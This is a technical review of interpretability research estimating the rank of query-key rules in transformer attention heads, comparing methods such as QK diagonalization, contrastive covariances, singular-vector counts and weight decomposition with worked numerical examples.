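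Lin and colleagues also used these units to explain a mistake in a position where White can give checkmate with the queen. The model gives that move a probability of 28.8%, and gives a pawn capture 35.8%. They removed units one at a time and measured how later units and the move probabilities changed. One path carried information about the bishop that supports the checkmate. The low probability of checkmate seemed to come from units that gave too much weight to defensive duties around a pawn. They present this as a possible explanation. It is based on interventions in the original model, so the replacement layers don't have to be exact copies, but it still assumes that their units are the right things to remove.

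### Letting each unit have the rank it needs

Before settling on a single output direction, Jermyn and colleagues tried letting training choose the rank. Their attention replacement layer is a wide attention layer with many heads, each with its own QK and OV circuits. They trained it to match the original layer's output while keeping every head as simple as possible. If this worked, each head would be one attentional feature, and researchers could also explain in a new way why the layer attends where it does.

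The difficult part is to define "simple". A penalty that always favors rank 1 would break induction into pieces, while one that is too tolerant would leave unrelated rules in the same head. Jermyn and colleagues settled on the penalty

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

for each head, where W_QK and W_OV are the matrices of its two circuits. The symbol ‖·‖_* stands for the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

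A small example shows why β has to lie in this range. It compares two behaviours, assuming that every singular value is 1 and that the directions involved are perpendicular. The first consists of two fixed-pair rules, each of which attends from one particular token to another and writes one direction. The second is a small induction behaviour that matches either of two words with its earlier occurrence and copies either of two words that may have followed. Each behaviour needs a rank-2 QK circuit and a rank-2 OV circuit when packed into one head. The table gives the total penalty for β = 0.75.

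| Behaviour | One head | Rank-1 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed-pair rules | (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83 | 2 heads, total 2 |
| Induction with two matches and two words to copy | (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83 | 4 heads, total 4 |

The penalty is lower when the fixed-pair rules are in separate heads and induction is in a single head. Splitting induction raises the penalty because either match can occur with either copied word, so rank-1 heads would have to cover all four combinations. In general, n fixed-pair rules have a penalty of n^{2β} in one head and n in separate heads, so splitting them lowers the penalty only if β is above ½. Induction with N matches and M copied directions has a penalty of (NM)^β in one head and NM in rank-1 heads, so keeping it in one head lowers the penalty only if β is below 1. With β between ½ and 1, the penalty therefore favors rank-1 heads for fixed-pair rules and a higher-rank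 head for induction.

The nuclear norm of the QK matrix is slow to compute, but penalising the sum of squared entries of W_Q and W_K has the same effect. This works because many pairs of W_Q and W_K give the same QK matrix, and the smallest sum of squared entries among them is exactly twice the nuclear norm.

The method produced some heads that implemented specific fixed-pair rules and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think the most likely cause is that they never trained the layer well. It was hard to run so many full heads efficiently, and they had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible loss functions and settings. They believe the approach can probably work, though not easily.

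The researchers turned to simpler experiments that each address one part of the problem. Multitoken transcoders describe what information moves and between which tokens, but they don't explain the original attention patterns. To explain those, the researchers began work on QK diagonalization, which breaks a head's attention scores into contributions from matched query and key features. They also suggested using multitoken features with several output directions, in a range of sizes, to capture behaviours that are split up when each feature has only one direction.

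## How many dimensions real attention rules use

Luger and colleagues leave open whether most attentional features fit in rank 2 to 6 or whether some need nearly all of a head's 64 or 128 dimensions. No one can measure this directly yet, because no one has a confirmed list of attentional features. Existing estimates are indirect and measure different things.

### Rebuilding attention patterns from rank-1 features

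Jermyn and colleagues tested rank 1 with a method they call QK diagonalization. It trains two encoders for a head, one for query vectors and one for key vectors. Each encoder produces a long list of feature activations. QK attribution considers every pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature, but here feature m on the query side interacts only with feature m on the key side. If s_m and t_m are the two activations, the rebuilt score is

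$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_m s_m(q_i)\; t_m(k_j)$$

A softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern. Training reduces the squared difference between this pattern and the head's real one and penalises active features. If this worked well, researchers could display each feature much like a transcoder neuron, with one list of example tokens for the query side and another for the key side.

An attention score is already a sum of d_head products, so the method is useful only if far fewer than d_head features are active. Jermyn and colleagues aimed for this and for a normalised squared error of at most about 0.25, a lenient target that leaves roughly a quarter of the variation in the pattern unexplained. They struggled to find any set-up with rank-1 features that met both conditions.

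In almost every version they tried, about 1,000 induction features made nearly all of the net contribution to the attention scores, however many features were available. When they trained on one head at a time, the other features were almost never active. When they trained on all the heads of a layer together, the other features were active but cancelled out, because half raised the scores and half lowered them. Adding features made no difference to the error for a given number of active features, whereas in an autoencoder it normally reduces that error.

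The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features can't reproduce how attention patterns form, though they also considered that something may have been wrong with the training. They turned to features of higher rank, where each encoder is a matrix and each feature contributes a dot product of two short vectors. They had worked on the method only briefly and gave no results for the high-rank version.

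The induction features are readable. One handles induction on surnames, another on syllables in words that start with C or K, and another on words for directions. But a rank-1 feature can only attend from any surname to whatever followed an earlier surname, whether or not the two surnames match. To match each surname with itself, the head would have to combine several features. The 1,000 features may therefore be pieces of a few matching rules, just as a thousand single-name heads could replace one head that matches names. The experiment is evidence against rank 1 as a general format for attentional features, but it doesn't show whether they need rank 2 or rank 100.

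### Isolating one property with contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues give actual estimates of rank in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, and most of them are low. Their method starts with a property that might affect attention, such as a word's category. For many queries q, they collect one key k⁺ that matches the query in this property and one key k⁻ that does not, and they keep everything else as similar as possible. They then average the outer products of queries and keys and take the difference:

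$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{+\mathsf T}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{-\mathsf T}\big]$$

Anything the two keys share cancels out. The diagonal entries of ΔC sum to the average amount by which the matching key's score exceeds the other key's, before division by the square root of d_head. Singular value decomposition then gives the query-side and key-side directions that carry the property. The estimated rank is the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up at least 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

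The researchers first tried the method on small heads, with a d_head of 8 or 16, that they had trained to find an item matching the query in two hidden properties. They knew how many dimensions each property had, and the method recovered these numbers when the head had room to store both properties in separate dimensions. When it didn't, the head stored them in overlapping dimensions and the estimates were wrong.

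Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, whose heads have 128 dimensions, and to Qwen3 4B. In one task, the prompt lists items from several categories, and the model must name those in one category. In the other, the prompt lists which of nine boxes each of nine objects is in, and the model must name the box that holds one of the objects. A head can find that box by the object's name or its place in the list.

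| Property that the contrast isolates | Estimated rank |
|---|---|
| Category, such as fruit or animal | 1 for each of five categories |
| Place in the list | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 |

To test whether these directions affect attention, the researchers swapped the components of two keys along these directions. In the category heads, swapping the five category dimensions moved some but not all of the attention, for example from fruits to animals. In the box heads, swapping either the place or the identity moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. Breaking individual scores down into place, identity and a remainder still left some of the score unexplained. The heads therefore use more dimensions than the estimates cover.

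The rank of 1 for categories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the set-up almost guarantees it. To calculate ΔC for fruit, the researchers use only queries that ask for fruit. If all these queries were equal to one vector q̄, then

$$\Delta C = \bar q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k^{+}] - \mathbb{E}[k^{-}]\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

and this has rank 1 whatever the rank of the head's rule. The same is true if the queries vary but do so independently of the keys.

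A small example shows how much depends on the choice of queries. Suppose a head matches four values with themselves, and both the query and the key for each value are one of the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the query is always (1, 0), the matching key is (1, 0) and the other three keys average (−1/3, 0). If we use all four queries equally often, the result is different:

$$\Delta C_{\text{one query}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta C_{\text{all queries}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

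The estimated rank is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the head and its rule are the same. The five categories can likewise be read as five rank-1 rules or as one rule of rank up to 5, "attend to items of the requested category". Lee and colleagues combine the five directions into one subspace for their interventions. They also found clear clusters when they plotted the keys for 13 categories, so a contrast that pooled more categories might well have a higher rank.

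The estimates for place and identity are more informative because their queries cover many values. As the researchers added objects, these estimates levelled off, at a different level in each head. This suggests that the heads pack many objects into a limited number of shared dimensions, as in the theoretical constructions with random directions. The rank of 9 or 10 for identity is close to the number of objects in each prompt, and a lookup table with one fixed-pair rule per object would have about the same rank, but the table's rank would keep growing with the number of objects.

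Two features of the method can make its estimates too low. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the first accounts for just over 99% of the sum of squares, so the method reports rank 1 and drops a term that is a tenth as strong. The singular values of ΔC, unlike its exact rank, also depend on the basis chosen for the queries and keys. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that the method can measure the dimensions of a property only if a researcher has already thought of it.

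### Counting singular vectors

A head's singular vectors give researchers a list of candidate directions, so they don't have to choose any in advance. Franco and colleagues describe how this approach developed. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that heads in different layers communicate through low-rank subspaces defined by the singular vectors of their weights. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) showed that one head can carry out several independent computations along different singular directions, although some directions remained hard to interpret. Franco and Crovella (2025) used singular vectors to trace which heads send each other signals that affect the output.

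Attention depends on differences between scores, so Franco and colleagues subtract the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token. They split this difference into one term per pair of singular vectors and count the fewest terms whose sum reaches the total. Their test prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the Pythia-160M heads that earlier work had linked to this task, 1 to 4 of the 64 terms were typically enough, and the number fell during training. Most of the corresponding heads in GPT-2 also needed few terms.

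When the researchers kept the singular values but rotated the singular vectors at random, the scores no longer broke down into a few large terms, so that pattern isn't due only to a few singular values being much larger than the rest. This supports their earlier argument that singular vectors line up with features. The pattern was much less clear in some heads, possibly because they respond to more features.

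The count is a poor estimate of a rule's rank because it ignores negative terms. If the terms are 5, 4, 3, −5 and −3, they add up to 4, and the first term alone reaches that total. The count is therefore 1, although all five terms are large. The count also applies to only one pair of tokens at a time. A head could use two directions for "Mary", two others for "John", and all 64 over a longer list of names.

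The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, which fits the results of Sanyal and colleagues. This matters for two efficiency papers from the second half of 2026 that use a head's singular values to estimate how many dimensions it uses. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) calculates an effective rank, which is low if a few singular values dominate. It treats heads with a low effective rank as retrieval heads, which may have to search the whole text for matching content, and heads with a high effective rank as streaming heads. *Attend at the Right Resolution* (2026) uses each head's dominant directions to select which parts of a long text the head attends to. The selected parts contain 88.1% of the attention that the full calculation would assign.

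That is a good result for a method meant to save computation, and it suggests that a head's dominant directions are enough to find most of the tokens it attends to. But a head may give much of its attention to tokens from which it copies almost nothing, so the missing 12% could include what matters most. Effective rank is also measured over all of a head's weights together, so it doesn't distinguish one high-rank rule from many rank-1 rules.

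### Sparse pairs of features

Bilinear sparse dictionary learning, which Lee and colleagues mention as related work, learns query-side and key-side features and a mask that removes most of the interactions between them. The remaining pairs show which query features respond to which key features, much like a QK attribution that holds for all texts.

A short list of pairs is easier to read than a long one, but its length does not determine the rank. Here are two masks for three query-side features (rows) and three key-side features (columns), where 1 means that a pair raises the score and 0 means that it has no effect:

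$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mask on the left pairs each of three features with itself, so it has three pairs and rank 3. The mask on the right has nine pairs but only rank 1, because it pairs every query feature with the same three key features. If the features are names, the left mask represents the rule "attend to the same name" and the right one represents "from any name, attend to any name". A sparse mask can therefore represent a high-rank rule, and is likely to when the rule is a matching one. Sparsity helps if a person can read all the surviving pairs or see what they have in common.

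### Six dimensions for counting characters

The best fully described example of a rule above rank 1 is the line-break heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which compare a line's character count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions account for 95% of the variation among the averages. Replacing only the part of the vector in this six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

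The researchers also trained probes, which are directions that detect a particular character count or line width. In the residual stream, the probe for a count and the probe for the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key weights transform the probes, each count probe lines up almost perfectly with the probe for a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

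Two dimensions would be enough for a score that peaks at the right width, but the peak would be very broad. The table compares two idealised heads for 150 values arranged in a loop. The first head places the values on one circle, which takes two dimensions. The second uses three circles, and so six dimensions. Its values go round the first circle once, the second twice and the third four times, and its score is the average of the three cosines.

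| Distance from the best-matching value | Score with 2 dimensions | Score with 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 75 | −1.00 | 0.33 |

With six dimensions, the score drops much faster near the peak, so the head distinguishes neighbouring values more easily. But the score also has a smaller second peak at a distance of 75. Gurnee and colleagues found such ripples in Haiku and call them ringing. They show that ripples appear whenever a model fits a long, curved sequence of values into a few dimensions. The softmax makes the ripples mostly harmless because the main peak is higher.

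If the query side of the rule depends only on the character count, its rank is between 2 and about 6, the range Luger and colleagues consider tractable. The OV side needs even fewer dimensions. For each of three heads the researchers examined, the outputs for different numbers of remaining characters lie almost along a single line, and only the sum of the three heads' outputs forms a two-dimensional curve.

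The same mechanism also shows how a rule of higher rank can look like a collection of rank-1 rules. Ten sparse features, each active over its own range, represent the character count. QK attribution paired a query-side feature for a count of 35 to 50 with a key-side feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Someone who saw only that pair might report a rank-1 rule about medium-length lines. A complete list of such pairs would describe the head fairly accurately but be much longer than "attend when the line is almost full". Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". They avoided it because they knew which quantity the model was tracking, and they expect the geometric approach to be difficult for concepts that are harder to quantify.

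### Splitting the weights into rank-1 parts

The strongest case for rank-1 parts comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer, each with a d_head of 128. They then wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts and a small remainder. A separate network predicts which parts the model needs at each token. They trained the decomposition to keep the model's output about the same even when an adversarial search switches off the other parts, fully or partially, in the most damaging combinations. This rules out many decompositions that reproduce the output without reflecting how the model works.

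Splitting W_Q and W_K in this way also splits the attention score. Let query part c read the direction v_c and write u_c, and let key part c′ read v′_c′ and write u′_c′. With rotary embeddings, the score is

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^{\mathsf T} R(j-i)\,u'_{c'}\big)\,(v'_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

Each term multiplies one reading of the query token, one reading of the key token, and a factor that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The readings are the same for all heads in the layer, but the distance factor differs between heads. One pair of readings can therefore describe a behaviour that several heads share.

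In the second of the four layers, a single pair accounts for attention to the previous token and others just before it. Its distance factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When the researchers removed the pair's query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most other query parts changed average attention very little. When they subtracted the pair's contribution from the scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately.

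This is a short description of something that several heads do together. It is also close to the easiest possible case. The model needs the query part on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%, so the behaviour depends mostly on the distance between tokens and hardly at all on what they are. The distance factor can combine cosine waves from all 64 rotary pairs in a head. The query-key pair reads from the residual stream with rank 1, but it may still use many of the head's 128 dimensions to produce the right curve over distance.

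Another behaviour in the same layer depends more on content. A query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key part for "it" and with another for words such as "there". Together they help to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", although they also respond when the "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence. In a given head and at a given distance, the two pairs contribute

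$$(v\cdot x_i)\,\big(\alpha\, v'_1\cdot x_j + \beta\, v'_2\cdot x_j\big)$$

where α and β are the two distance factors. The second bracket is itself a single reading of the key token, so the two pairs have a combined rank of only 1. We could describe them as two rules, or as one rule that attends from such a verb to "it" or "there".

The decomposition doesn't show which description is right, because Bushnaq and colleagues require every part to have rank 1. They expect a complete mechanism to consist of one or more parts, and they group parts that the model needs at the same tokens. They point out that this method can't group a query part with a key part if the model needs them at different positions, as may happen in induction. Many of the parts are interpretable by themselves, which is good evidence that they are useful units. But the sparse features for ranges of character counts are also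 interpretable by themselves, even though they are pieces of one curve. The researchers analysed three attention behaviours in detail, but none was a rule that matches many different tokens with themselves, where rank 1 is most likely to fail.

The total number of parts may be more informative about rank than the rank of each part. The layer has only 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts. Every term in the score starts with a reading by one query part, so if we keep only the active parts, each head's QK circuit has a rank of at most 15 at any distance, compared with a d_head of 128. This bound covers everything the head does, not just one rule.

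There are good reasons not to generalise from this result. The model is tiny, and this layer has by far the fewest active parts of the four. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that their network predicted to be necessary, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that higher loss after only 8% to 12% of its training. Rare or subtle attention rules may be part of what was lost. A longer adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal changed the output drastically.

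*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026) also derives query-side and key-side units from the weights, then uses them for QK attribution on individual prompts. Before interpreting any units, it checks that the rebuilt attention pattern is still close to the original head's. This check addresses the problem that stopped QK diagonalization, where the rebuilt patterns were too inaccurate for the features to explain the head.

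### Comparing the estimates

These studies do not contradict each other as much as their numbers suggest, because each number answers a different question.

| Study | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues | Rank-1 features active at once when rebuilding a head's attention pattern | No accurate fit with far fewer than d_head |
| Lee and colleagues | Dimensions that carry one chosen property | 1 per category, 2–3 for place, 9–10 for identity |
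| Franco and colleagues | Singular-vector terms that make up one score | Typically 1–4 of 64 |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Terms kept per head in the late layers, at almost no cost in accuracy | 29 of 64 on average |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Dimensions that represent 150 character counts | 6 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Active query parts in a whole layer | 15, with a d_head of 128 |

Suppose a head matches 1,000 names with themselves, using all 64 of its dimensions. A contrast limited to "Mary" would give a rank of about 1, while one that pools all the names could give up to 64. A count of singular-vector terms for one pair of tokens might be anywhere in between, and a list of fixed-pair rules would have 1,000 entries. A rule can therefore have very high rank even when single examples give low numbers.

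The most relevant estimates cover many values of one property. They are 2 to 3 dimensions for place in a list, at most about 6 for the character count, and 9 to 10 for the identity of an object. All are far below 128, and they support the guess by Luger and colleagues that many attentional features have a modest rank, although matching objects by identity takes more than the 2 to 6 dimensions they had in mind. The evidence for higher rank, from QK diagonalization and from Lorsa's loss of accuracy at smaller QK dimensions, concerns whole heads or layers, which can implement many low-rank rules at once.

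The low estimates also come from a biased sample. Researchers can only measure the dimensions of a property they can vary, and simple properties such as position, length or the name of an object are the easiest to vary. The best candidates for a higher rank are the answer selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression would be easier to measure, because its rule is already precise enough for researchers to construct matching and non-matching keys for thousands of words.
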